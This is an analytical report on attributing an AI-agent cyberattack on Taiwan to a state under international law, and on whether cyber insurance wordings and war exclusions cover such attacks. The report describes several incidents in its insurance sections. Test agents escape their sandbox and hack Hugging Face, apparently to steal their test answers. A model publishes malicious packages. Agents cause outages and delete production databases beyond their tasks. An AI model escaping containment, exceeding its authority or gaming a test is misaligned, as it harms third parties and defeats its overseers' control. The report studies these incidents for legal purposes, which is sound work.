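On 26 August 2026, thirteen days after Taiwan's statement, the US Justice Department announced that it had seized internet domains belonging to two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and broke into them. QTRouter passed hackers' traffic through hijacked devices so that attacks appeared to come from somewhere else. In a press release quoted in Security Affairs' *FBI Seizes China-Linked Hacking Platforms QScan and QTRouter Used Against Critical Infrastructure*, the department called QTFY, the group behind the platforms, state-sponsored and named its employer, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company.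 Nothing published connects QTFY with the July attack.

The FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force published a good deal of evidence for this accusation in *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026). QTFY had business relationships with two units of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Its members included former soldiers who used their contacts to win contracts. Distinctive software identifiers, sent from Chinese internet addresses, indicated that both QTFY staff and Chinese government personnel had used QTRouter. The agencies also list attacks and attempted attacks from 2018 to June 2026, including a 2021 attack in which QTFY installed remote-access malware on systems in Taiwan's energy sector.

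According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, an affidavit names the ministry and the Chinese army as the platforms' main users. Investigators also traced addresses from a 2019 attack on NASA to locations and email accounts in China.

Officials and journalists have called both QTFY and the hackers who attacked Taiwan "China-linked", but on very different evidence. The evidence on QTFY consists of a named company, its government clients and years of internet traffic, while the evidence on the hackers who attacked Taiwan is mostly the script in their files.

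The case against QTFY does not establish which attacks the Chinese state ordered. The FBI said the group had customers outside the government, and its members bought and sold access to victims' networks on freelance markets. In CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform*, Josh Picolet of the security company Team Cymru described the group as an example of "how state-linked contracting networks actually operate". Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that the US government had earlier attributed another network of hijacked devices, Raptor Train, to a different Chinese technology company.

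A US court authorised the seizures, which it could do under domestic law without deciding whether China is responsible under international law.

China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the US statement "lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head", according to *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times. He said China combats hacking in accordance with the law, and accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center. In the article's account, he did not address the company, its contracts or the traffic data. His claim that the US statement offered no evidence is hard to defend, although the Americans described the business relationships without reproducing any contracts.

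### What an accuser has to publish

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed that accusations that a state has organised wrongful acts "should be substantiated". They also agreed that signs that an attack came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. QTRouter, for example, was meant to make attacks seem to come from other countries.

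The experts' wording does not specify how much evidence is enough or who gets to see it. Chen and colleagues found no government that accepts a legal duty to publish its evidence. Germany thinks explaining an accusation makes others more likely to accept it, and Russia argues that states should not accuse each other publicly without supplying technical evidence. The two Chinese members of the four-author team warn that secret evidence raises the risk of false accusations and unjustified retaliation. That worry is reasonable, but publishing evidence can show hackers how investigators found them.

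### The rules of state responsibility

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules for legal attribution in its articles on *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but Chen and colleagues conclude that states and courts treat the ones on attribution as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. A UN survey counted 392 references to the articles in 163 cases between 2001 and early 2016.

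Under Article 2, a state commits a wrong only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Articles 4 to 11 cover attribution, and four of them matter most for hacking. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding 2017 book by an international group of legal experts, applies the same rules to cyber operations.

| Article | Whose conduct | What an accuser must show | Tallinn Manual 2.0 |
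|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | An organ of the state, such as its army or an intelligence service | The organ or its member acted in an official capacity | Rule 15 |
| 5 | A body outside the state that holds governmental authority | The state's law gave it that authority, and it was using it at the time | Rule 15 |
| 8 | A private person or group | They were acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Rule 17(a) |
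| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the other articles do not cover | The state "acknowledges and adopts the conduct in question as its own" | Rule 17(b) |

Article 4 can also cover a group that has no official status but depends completely on the state and has no autonomy. Article 5 might cover a security company that a government hires to run national cyber defence, but probably not one that only sells the government software, because selling software is ordinary business and not an exercise of public power. Article 11 requires the state to accept responsibility for an attack clearly and at the highest level, and approving of the attack or benefiting from it is not enough. China's denial therefore rules out this route for QTFY.

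Different QTFY attacks could therefore have different legal results. If Chinese officials used QTRouter themselves as part of their jobs, Article 4 applies and the company's status doesn't matter. If the ministry told the company to break into a particular network, Article 8 applies. If the company stole data on its own initiative and then sold it to the government, probably none of the four articles makes the theft an act of the state.

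### How much control is enough

Article 8 is the hardest to apply because states rarely leave written instructions for hackers. Two international courts have disagreed on what counts as control.

In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that the United States would have been responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed, trained and equipped, only if it had had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. According to Chen and colleagues, this test requires the state to control the specific operation from beginning to end and be able to make it fail. Their example is a state that secretly hires a software company to hide malicious code in a popular program, oversees the work and makes sure the program reaches its targets.

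The appeals judges at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) preferred a looser test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. The ICTY's summary, *The Prosecutor v. Dusko Tadic*, says a state has "overall control" of an armed group if it helps plan and supervise the group's military operations, in addition to financing and equipping it. The state need not order each action. The judges' reason, quoted in the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, was that courts and states had accepted that a state was responsible in cases with less control than the Nicaragua test requires.

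Most scholars still apply effective control, and so do the Netherlands, Brazil, Norway and Ireland in their published positions on cyber operations. The International Court of Justice kept to it in 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia. Supporters say it prevents states from being held responsible for groups they merely helped. Critics reply that a state can deliberately keep its dealings with hackers just below the threshold, and so gain from an attack without being held responsible. Chen and colleagues think overall control might one day become a special rule for cyber operations, but has not yet.

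Switching to the overall control test would help less than it seems to, because the judges designed it for organised armed groups and many hacker collectives are too loosely organised to qualify. Under either test, a state can shelter hackers, tolerate them, or even give them money and tools without being legally responsible for their attacks. This helps explain why Chatham House (2026) finds important limits on what international law can do about hackers who work as state proxies.

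The choice between the tests does not yet matter for the July attack, because a court would apply either one to the operator's relationship with a state, and nobody has publicly identified the operator.

### Who answers for an AI agent

Article 8 applies to a "person or group of persons", and an AI agent is neither. It is a tool, so attribution depends on who deployed it and whether that person acted for a state. If an intelligence officer uses agents to attack a foreign ministry, the officer's state is responsible even if the agents chose most of the steps.

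In *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, Marques (2026) argues that AI creates no legal vacuum and that a state deploying an AI system should be responsible for its reasonably foreseeable effects, even unintended ones. This would include harm from a system the state failed to test or supervise, or from someone else tampering with the system through a well-known weakness. In Marques's view, only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might relieve the state of responsibility. Marques cites Stuxnet, malware that spread well beyond the particular industrial control systems it was reportedly designed for.

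Other writers are less sure that the existing rules will still work. Chen and colleagues observe that systems with little human involvement can obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that sovereignty, attribution and due diligence all depend on identifiable human intent, and that automated defences strain this foundation. The experts discussing the law of war at the November 2025 workshop also disagreed. Some thought existing law is generally sufficient because AI changes the degree of cyber operations and not their kind. Others thought the technology was changing too quickly to be confident of that. The Lieber Institute account agrees with the first group in its conclusions.

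The writers disagree partly because they have different cases in mind. A defensive system may respond to an intrusion by disrupting a server abroad that nobody chose as a target, which makes it hard to tell what the state intended. Intent is much clearer in the July attack, because somebody built a system for breaking into computers and used it for that.

Attribution is harder when an agent does more than its operator asked. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs do even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, and Marques relies on this rule. But Article 7 covers only organs and bodies with governmental authority. Chen and colleagues write that when a private group acting on a state's instructions under Article 8 goes beyond them, the actions beyond those instructions are not attributable to the state.

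Suppose a state had instructed the operator of the July attack to steal records from the justice ministry, and the agents then began scanning energy companies on their own. The scans would count as acts of the state if the operator were an army unit, but might not if it were a contractor acting only on instructions. A state could exploit this by giving a contractor narrow instructions and letting it use agents with wide discretion. Extending Marques's foreseeability standard to contractors would close this loophole, but would require changing the law. Under current law, a court might partly close it by reading the instructions broadly, since they need not be detailed.

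Autonomy might also make effective control harder to prove. In the 2025 campaign, people approved each move from searching to breaking in and made the final decision on what to steal. A state that controlled those people could have halted the operation at several points. According to Dream, the agents in the Taiwan attack changed tactics without human direction. The operator could presumably still have switched the system off, but an accuser would have to show that the state could have made the operator do so.

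Better records might help with attribution. *State International Responsibility for Autonomous Weapons and Cyber Operations* proposes tracking a system through its design, deployment and use, so that responsibility can attach to decisions at each stage. This could work well for armies that have to document what they buy, but it is less promising for secret operations, where investigators depend on the hackers being careless with their files.

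### Evidence and the burden of proof

The Commission's articles do not cover evidence, and the Chinese and European members of Chen's team disagree about several of the questions this leaves open. The Chinese authors think the victim state generally has to prove its accusation even outside court. The European authors agree that a state should support its claims, but would apply the burden of proof, in the strict sense, only in courts and tribunals. Neither group accepts a proposal to reverse the burden, which would make the state where an attack originated prove its innocence.

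The European and Chinese authors also differ on how strong the evidence must be. The European authors find no fixed standard outside court, so a state that retaliates against the wrong country may itself break the law. The Chinese authors want a minimum threshold but concede that it may be impossible to define clearly. The prevailing view is that a harsher response needs stronger proof. By that standard, the simplified Chinese in the Taiwan files might justify a diplomatic inquiry, but it is far too weak to justify countermeasures.

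The Chinese and European authors also disagree about whether a state may base a public accusation on evidence that investigators obtained unlawfully, for instance by hacking into the attackers' machines. The Chinese authors would generally not allow it. The European authors would, as long as the accusation is correct and the state answers separately for how it got the evidence. This could matter a great deal for agent logs, because the most useful ones are likely to be on the operator's computers.

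### Whether Taiwan could bring a claim

Even if Taiwan could prove that China ran the operation, it would still have to show that the operation breached international law. The Tallinn Manual holds that peacetime cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, although the methods used may be. Some governments regard an intrusion into another state's systems as a breach of sovereignty, but Britain does not accept that such a rule exists. Stealing personnel records also falls well short of a use of force, which several governments, according to Marques, judge by effects such as death, physical destruction or severe disruption of critical infrastructure.

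Taiwan's status is a further obstacle. The Commission's articles give the right to make a claim to an injured "State", and only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and most governments do not formally recognise Taiwan as a state. Taiwan can still accuse China publicly, and has often done so, but it has few places to take a legal dispute.

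A claim based on due diligence would be easier to prove, because the accuser would not need to show that the state instructed or controlled the attackers. The European authors hold that a state must at least stop an ongoing wrongful cyber operation that comes from its territory or passes through its infrastructure, whoever is behind it. But the state can act only if it finds out in time, and according to Tenable's dates, the July campaign was over before Taiwan issued its first alert.

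## Whether an attack run by AI agents triggers a cyber policy

The policyholder has to show that an attack was the kind of event the policy covers before anyone argues over which state was behind it. An attack like the one on Taiwan should usually qualify, because somebody set the agents to work. The policy's wording matters more when a company's own agent causes the loss, or when an agent that a developer is testing gets into another company's systems.

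### How a policy defines the event

In the insuring agreement, the insurer promises to pay certain losses from a named event, such as a "security breach". The policy defines that event, often using other defined terms, so a reader may have to look up two or three definitions to learn whether the event must involve an attacker.

Some American forms base their definitions on the breach, while some British forms base theirs on the attacker. Chubb takes the American approach in a sample form for small businesses, as do Beazley and the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which insures lawyers, when they define the services they pay for after a breach. Among the British forms, Hiscox's *Cyber and data Policy wording* (2018) and a later version (2022) both define a "hacker", and the *Cyber Risk Insurance Policy Summary* (2017) defines unauthorised access by who gets in.

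| Form | What has to happen | Does it need a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Chubb, US | "any actual or reasonably suspected Network Security Failure" | Not in these words |
| Beazley, US | An "actual or reasonably suspected data breach or security breach" | Not in these words |
| Hiscox, UK, 2018 | "Anyone" who "maliciously targets you" gets in, solely by defeating security electronically | Yes, a malicious one |
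| Hiscox, UK, 2022 | "Anyone, including an employee of yours", gains unauthorised access or use | Yes, but malice is unnecessary |
| *Cyber Risk Insurance Policy Summary*, UK, 2017 | "any person" without authority, employees included, gets into and uses the system | Yes |

The American terms have their own definitions, which may still refer to a person. Beazley's form mentions "an unauthorized person", but only to describe the laws that require companies to notify people after a breach, so the phrase probably does not narrow the trigger.

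The words "reasonably suspected" in Chubb's incident-response cover also help policyholders, because a company can claim for the response before it knows whether anyone got in. An energy company that the agents only scanned in July might therefore recover the cost of investigating, if it had good grounds for suspicion.

The Association of British Insurers' customer guide, *What does cyber insurance cover?*, also defines a cyber event by what happened: "any actual or suspected unauthorised IT system access, electronic attack, or privacy breach". A court would go by the policy, though, not the guide.

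Under American and English law, the policyholder normally has to prove that a loss falls within the insuring agreement, and the insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies. If the word "hacker" is in the insuring agreement, any doubt about whether there was one hurts the policyholder. The law firm Reed Smith points out that autonomous attacks can hide their origins, which makes the cause of a loss hard to prove. It advises policyholders to ask for wording that covers "unattributable events".

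If the wording is unclear, courts tend to read it against the insurer that wrote it. American courts apply this rule fairly readily, though some hesitate when a large company negotiated the wording with its own lawyers. English courts treat it more as a last resort, after asking what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean. In both countries the rule applies only when the wording has two plausible readings, so a judge who thinks "anyone" is clear will not use the rule to read it as "anyone or anything".

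### Johnson's warning and the replies

According to Legal 500's *Tim Johnson*, Johnson heads the insurance wordings team at Browne Jacobson, which advises insurers and brokers and often rewrites policies in plain English. Sellers reports his warning in one sentence without the reasoning, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. The insurer agrees to pay for what a hacker does, and the policy defines a hacker as a person. An AI agent is not a person, so an attack by an autonomous agent may not count as the work of a "hacker".

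His firm had raised a broader version of this a year earlier. Pallas (2025), in *Silent AI threat to insurers*, warned that insurers who don't revise old wordings may cover risks they never meant to, or refuse claims they meant to pay. Healy, McCoy and Hopkins (2026), in *Claude Mythos, silent AI and the insurance industry's next inflection point*, ask how terms such as "security failure" and "malicious act" apply to an attack without direct human involvement. They expect disputes because most cyber wordings do not mention AI.

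It is unclear how many cyber policies require a human attacker. Reed Smith wrote in 2025 that most refer to unauthorised access by a person, "as opposed to AI". Rosanes likewise writes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that most current wordings require a human intruder or malicious code that a human deployed. Two executives at the broker Willis Towers Watson disagree in Airmic's *Will Claude Mythos impact the coverage and cost of cyber insurance?* (2026), writing that insurers generally base triggers on the incident, whatever the attacker's method, and that the use of AI does not currently activate exclusions in standard cover.

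None of the three sources quotes a policy or gives a count. Brokers have a reason to reassure customers and law firms have a reason to worry them, so neither side's claim about "most" policies deserves much weight. The published policy forms do show that both kinds of wording exist.

Johnson's argument, as reported, also leaves out the operator. Even if an agent is not a person, whoever launched it is, and that person gains access through the agent. Insurance lawyers have already met a simpler case in the computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine without its author choosing each victim. An insurer would struggle to argue that the author is therefore not a hacker. An AI agent differs from a worm because it also chooses its methods, but none of the definitions in these forms depends on who chose the method.

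Browne Jacobson seems to accept much of this. Its *When AI goes off-script*, which lists Johnson as the contact, says cyber policies have "broadly kept pace" with attacks in which people use language models as tools in a larger human-led operation. The firm considers the policy trigger an open question for fully autonomous systems. It points to a dispute over a data breach at UK Biobank, a medical research database, in which the parties also disputed the trigger, not the breach.

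### When an outsider sends the agents

Suppose the operator of the July attack had sent the same agents against a private electricity company with a cyber policy, and they had compromised its accounts. The attack should trigger Chubb's and Beazley's forms, because the company would have at least a suspected breach. Under the 2022 Hiscox wording, the operator would be the "anyone" who gained unauthorised access. The company would not need to know the operator's name or nationality to meet the definition, although nationality might matter later under the war exclusion.

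The company should meet these definitions even if the agents chose every step themselves. Rosanes, who is otherwise pessimistic about current policy wordings, agrees that AI-powered attacks fall within established triggers when a person directs the AI.

The older Hiscox wording is less favourable to the policyholder because it requires a hacker who "maliciously targets you". If an operator aimed at a government and the agents then added an energy company on their own, the insurer could argue that no person had targeted the company. The company would reply that an operator who lets agents pick victims is targeting everyone they pick. That seems the better reading, and if a court found both plausible, the rule on unclear wording would favour the company. The same wording also requires the hacker to get in "solely" by defeating security electronically, so it might not cover an attacker who typed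 in a stolen password, whether or not AI was involved.

An agent can also do damage that its operator did not want. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) cites a June 2026 case from the security company Gambit Security, in which an AI helping someone break into an Australian energy utility knocked a firewall offline. The operator wanted access, and nobody had told the AI to cause an outage. This makes no difference under the 2022 Hiscox definition, which the intrusion alone satisfies. The utility would still have to show that its policy covers the outage, as it would after any break-in.

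An AI agent's autonomy can change which part of a cyber policy pays. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* describes an attack that the security company Sysdig reported in early July as the first ransomware attack an AI agent had carried out from beginning to end. The agent took more than 600 actions and corrected its mistakes within seconds. It encrypted and then destroyed a production database, but it had displayed the encryption key only once and not kept it, so paying a ransom could not have recovered the data. Cover for extortion payments was therefore useless to the victim, and the loss fell on cover for lost data and interrupted business, which a company may have bought with a lower limit.

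For this kind of attack, clauses about the victim's own security may be a bigger obstacle to a claim than the definition of a hacker. The Willis Towers Watson executives list several such clauses that could matter more as AI speeds up attacks. Some policies limit or deny cover if the victim knew about a flaw and did not fix it, or did not install updates within a reasonable time. A company with old flaws like those in Taiwan's government websites could easily meet the policy's trigger and still lose much of its claim.

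Late discovery is another risk. Reed Smith advises policyholders to make sure the deadline for notifying the insurer runs from the day they first learn of an incident, not the day it happens. A company that raised the alarm as late as Taiwan did, by Tenable's dates, could miss a short deadline that started with the break-in.

### When a company's own agent causes the loss

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted production databases at the software company PocketOS, according to *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026). *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes a hypothetical example closer to a cyberattack. A company gives an agent access to its network to find and repair weaknesses, and the agent exploits one of them, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data.

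Johnson's gap applies in this case. The employee who launched the agent had permission and meant no harm, so the company cannot claim that the employee was the hacker. The agent also does not count as a rogue employee under the 2022 Hiscox wording, because that form defines an employee as an "individual". Having a human operator closes the gap only if that person had no right to be in the system.

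Even if the definition did not require a person, the company might not be covered, because it gave the agent valid credentials and so may have authorised its access. An insurer could argue that the company authorised everything those credentials allowed, while the company could argue that it authorised only repairs. The 2022 Hiscox wording covers unauthorised "use" as well as access, which would help the company if the agent counted as "anyone". Clear written limits on the agent's job would be useful evidence of what the company authorised, although some insurers may prefer to treat the episode as a bad business decision.

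The company may have a stronger claim under triggers that do not require an intruder. Besides a network security failure, Chubb's sample form covers an actual or suspected failure by the policyholder to "properly handle, manage, store, destroy, protect" protected data. If the agent in Morgan Lewis's example exposed customers' records, the company could rely on that clause without showing that a hacker was involved. Hopkins (2026), in *AI-related risks*, adds that claimants can often present an AI loss as a system failure or a privacy incident. Hopkins also notes that insurers often treat AI as software, and software as part of the "computer system", so a small change to either definition could have large, unintended effects.

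Other types of insurance may also pay. Morgan Lewis mentions crime policies, professional liability policies and technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover a technology company's liability for faulty work. But liability policies pay only when someone else brings a claim. CyberCube, an analytics company that models insurers' cyber losses, warns that a company may have no cover for its own recovery costs if its AI harms no one else. The PocketOS deletion could be such a case, at least for costs that no customer claims.

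Proving what an agent did may be harder than proving what an intruder did. Joani Green of the consultancy S-RM says ordinary logs may not be enough (Hinton, 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). Investigators would also want the agent's instructions, its outputs and a record of the tools it used. Morgan Lewis recommends keeping records of permissions and human approvals too. Without these records, a policyholder may be unable to show whether the agent exceeded its authority or merely used it badly.

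### When a developer's test agent gets out

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Rosanes reports that the agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then used Hugging Face users' credentials to get into its systems. About 700 agents took part, apparently to steal the answers to their test. Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent, according to Garlick's *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*.

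Rosanes argues that the intrusion does not clearly meet most definitions of a covered event, because no human directed it. For Hugging Face, this depends heavily on the policy's wording. A breach-based trigger should require only an unauthorised intrusion, which Hugging Face had. Under the 2022 Hiscox wording, Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI gained access through its agents. OpenAI is not an individual, but contracts commonly treat companies as persons, and the Hiscox definition does not require malice.

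The 2018 wording would be a much bigger problem. OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face, and nobody seems to have targeted it maliciously. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co describes the incident as involving no malicious activity and asks whether insurers will treat such intrusions as traditional cyber events. Another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, thinks the agents' conduct would ordinarily count as computer misuse under British law, but is less sure if OpenAI was only careless. Hugging Face has not disclosed a claim, so none of this has been tested.

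The developer's policy, by contrast, has to cover harm to somebody else. Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control an AI system. That helps an injured company find someone to sue, but does not settle whether the developer's insurer will pay. In September 2025 Erin Kenneally asked whether liability cover for network security would respond to lawsuits over an AI agent's unauthorised access, destruction of data or transmission of malicious code. *AI Risk Monitoring Failed. Claude Explained The Evidence Away* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed an example a year later. Its model Claude Mythos 5 was doing a security exercise that should have had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The model published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and 15 outside machines installed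 it. Anthropic believes that security companies ran all 15 as isolated test machines.

Under the 2017 British summary, cover can depend on the type of act. Its liability cover includes the "negligent or inadvertent transmission of Malware" to a third party, which fits the PyPI package quite well. But it defines unauthorised access as access to the policyholder's own computers, so a developer whose agent broke into another company's network, as OpenAI's did, would need to rely on another clause or an errors-and-omissions policy. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies are not public, so these comparisons show only how ordinary wording might apply.

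### How insurers were responding

In late August Reuters reported that MSIG, QBE and Beazley were among the insurers reviewing their cyber policies. The story, which drew on eight executives as well as analysts, started from the test-agent incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed and did not mention Taiwan. Insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. Serene Davis, QBE's global head of cyber, called AI "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and said that losses stay within a cyber policy if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident.

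QBE's approach works well for attacks by outsiders but is less helpful when a company's own agent goes wrong, because the insurer and the policyholder may disagree about whether a conventional incident happened. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that some insurers may treat an expensive decision as a non-cyber event if the agent that made it worked as designed. She also said insurers were discussing exclusions for cases where the failure of one AI model affects many organisations, which is a separate problem from defining an attacker.

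RAND, an American research institute, published a broader study, *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, on 16 September. Hinton (2026) describes its method in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson read the policy forms that insurers file with US state regulators, as well as databases of AI incidents, federal lawsuits and state laws. They sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that expressly cover them and those that do neither, which is the largest group. The same insurer can be in different groups for different products.

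RAND's evidence is strongest for the exclusions, which it found in the filings; it inferred the silent group by elimination. The filings come from state-licensed ("admitted") insurers, but much American cyber insurance comes from surplus-lines insurers, which usually do not have to file their forms. The study therefore cannot show how many cyber policies define a hacker as a person. Of the 713 public generative-AI incidents in its data, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes, so underwriters can learn little from the data about agents that break into networks.

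RAND thinks a policy that does not mention AI can still cover AI-related losses, but that a dispute is more likely. This is plausible, though the omission matters more for some losses than for others. If such a policy covers any security breach, it should not matter that the July attacker used AI agents. There is much more to argue about if the company's own agent makes a mistake. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic. They expect worries about insuring AI liability to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing liability policies already cover it without mentioning it.

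CyberCube published a grid in early September that insurers can use to find their own gaps. It sets six families of AI events against 11 types of policy, from cyber and crime to property and car liability, and asks the insurer to mark each combination as covered, unclear or excluded. The families are:

- legal claims over data, privacy and copyright
- faulty output
- faulty automated decisions
- physical harm
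- hostile use of AI
- failures at a shared supplier.

CyberCube left all 66 squares blank because the answers depend on each insurer's wording. The July attack clearly belongs under hostile use, and a deletion like the one at PocketOS belongs under faulty decisions. But Hinton puts the outage at the Australian utility under faulty decisions and physical harm, even though it happened during a break-in. So insurers could fill in the same grid differently even if they agree on what is covered. CyberCube also argues that cyber policies depend on distinguishing malicious from accidental acts, and that AI erases this distinction. The criticism is fair for the 2018 Hiscox wording but not for the 2022 one, which does not require malice.

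### New wordings, for and against cover

A few insurers have added wording about AI to their policies. In March 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added an endorsement, or amendment, for AI-related failures of computer security and for fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes. AXA XL added one later that year for companies that develop their own AI. It covers poisoned training data, infringement of rights in training data and breaches of the EU's AI Act, so it would do little for a company attacked by someone else's agents. In September 2026 Beazley confirmed that its cyber and technology errors-and-omissions policies contain wording that addresses AI-driven attacks. Beazley's wording comes closest of the three to answering Johnson, though Hinton does not quote it.

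National Law Review's *Defining Artificial Intelligence for Cyber and Data Privacy Insurance* (2025) observes that such wording may add no cover if AI is only the means of an attack that the policy already covers. The wording could still prevent a dispute over coverage, which would help a company that needs money quickly. The article also warns that AI is hard to define, and that a poor definition could produce results that neither the insurer nor the policyholder expected.

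Most AI exclusions are outside cyber policies. In January 2026, ISO, a Verisk business that writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions to general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury caused by generative AI. Berkley's exclusion is much broader and applies to almost any use of AI, including what executives say about it. In Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, a commentator named Bretschneider calls Berkley's definition of AI extremely broad.

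It is unclear how widely insurers use the ISO exclusions. Artzt and deVadoss write that most large insurers have adopted them or something broader. RAND has no data on how many have, although ISO forms of all kinds appear in more than 80 per cent of US property and casualty policies. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sees more insurers asking regulators for permission to use the exclusions, but this does not show that most have adopted them.

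Artzt and deVadoss also infer that companies may find the damage from outside attacks uninsured. This does not follow for stolen data, which companies normally claim for under a cyber policy. Physical harm is a more serious worry. If agents shut down a power supply and somebody was hurt, the electricity company's general liability insurer might invoke the AI exclusion, and the company's cyber policy might well exclude bodily injury.

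Cyber insurers could still follow with AI exclusions. In April, George Grimshaw of the broker Clear Group predicted that they would "perhaps" exclude AI-enabled attacks, according to *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026). Two other brokers in the article were calmer about AI's effect on the market. None of these accounts names a cyber insurer that had excluded an attack because AI agents carried it out. But the law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can narrow cover through a revised definition or an application question, which customers may overlook more easily than an exclusion with "AI" in its title.

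Philip James of Browne Jacobson expects insurers to distinguish between supervised and fully autonomous AI when policies come up for renewal. That distinction could work for a company's own agents, since the company decides how closely to supervise them, but it would work badly for an attacker's agents. The victim cannot control how closely the attacker supervises them, and usually could not prove it either.

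A simpler way for insurers to cover attacks by outside agents is to define the event as unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whoever or whatever obtains it, and leave AI undefined. For a company's own agents, the policy would need a separate clause specifying whether access counts as unauthorised once an agent goes beyond its assigned task.

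## When war and state-attack exclusions apply

A company whose claim meets the policy's trigger can still get nothing if the insurer proves that the war exclusion applies. Most insurers at Lloyd's of London follow one of four model clauses. Three of them would probably at least partly cover a theft of records like Taiwan's, even with proof that China was behind it, because the harm to the country was too small to trigger the exclusion. The fourth and strictest excludes every cyberattack by a state, so the whole payment depends on whether the attack is attributed to one.

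### From NotPetya to the Lloyd's requirement

In 2017, the NotPetya malware destroyed data at companies around the world. The American drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under a property policy that also covered damage to data and software. The policy excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action", and Merck's insurers argued that this included NotPetya. According to Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026), the CIA blamed Russia for the malware in 2018, and Britain later did the same.

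In 2023 a New Jersey appeal court ruled that the insurers could not use the exclusion to avoid paying. The case was settled in 2024, which leaves some uncertainty about the precedent, as IBM's *War exclusions and clauses* notes. Kennedys' *What is Hostile or Warlike?* explains that the court ruled against the insurers because the attack did not involve "traditional" warfare. The court said a reasonable policyholder would expect the exclusion to apply only to warfare of that kind. Attribution did not decide the case. Kennedys, a law firm that often acts for insurers, thinks the court was wrong, since the exclusion contains the word "hostile" but not "traditional". Simmons & Simmons think an English court might well decide differently. Kennedys is right that "hostile" is a broad word, but the insurers could have mentioned cyberattacks in the exclusion and did not.

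Cyber insurers did not make the same argument over NotPetya, according to Brown & Brown's *Cyber War Exclusions in Focus*. An underwriting specialist told Intelligent Insurer that the standard war clause at the time, NMA 464, dated from 1938 and did not contain the word "cyber".

Lloyd's is a market in which groups of insurers, called syndicates, share risks. In August 2022 it told them that, from March 2023, standalone cyber policies must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that "significantly impair" a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. The exclusion also had to make clear whether it applied to computers outside the affected state and give a "robust basis" for attributing an attack.

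Some syndicates complained that this put them at a disadvantage against insurers elsewhere, according to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024). Lloyd's updated its requirements in May 2024 through Turk's *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), but kept the basic rule. Since January 2025, it has also barred syndicates from using clauses that cover attacks that are part of a war but hit computers outside the warring countries, according to the Lloyd's Market Association.

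### The four model clauses

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the market's underwriters, published its model clauses in November 2021 and revised them in January 2023. The revised clauses have an A version, which includes wording on attribution, and a B version, which does not. All of them exclude war, but they treat a state's peacetime attacks differently:

- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), or LMA 5564A, excludes every cyber operation by a state, however little harm it does.
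- *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2*, or LMA 5565B, excludes an operation that does major harm to a state. Other state operations stay covered up to lower limits, which the insurer fills in.
- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3*, or LMA 5566A, has the same harm threshold but no lower limits.
- *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, or LMA 5567A, has the threshold too, and keeps cover for the policyholder's computers outside the harmed state.

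If a state's malware crippled one country's banks in peacetime and then spread to a factory in Ohio, the factory would lose its cover under LMA 5566A but keep it under LMA 5567A. LMA 5567A makes an exception for computers outside the attacked country, but not when the attack is part of a war. Because there had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014, an insurer could have argued that even LMA 5567A excluded Merck's loss from NotPetya.

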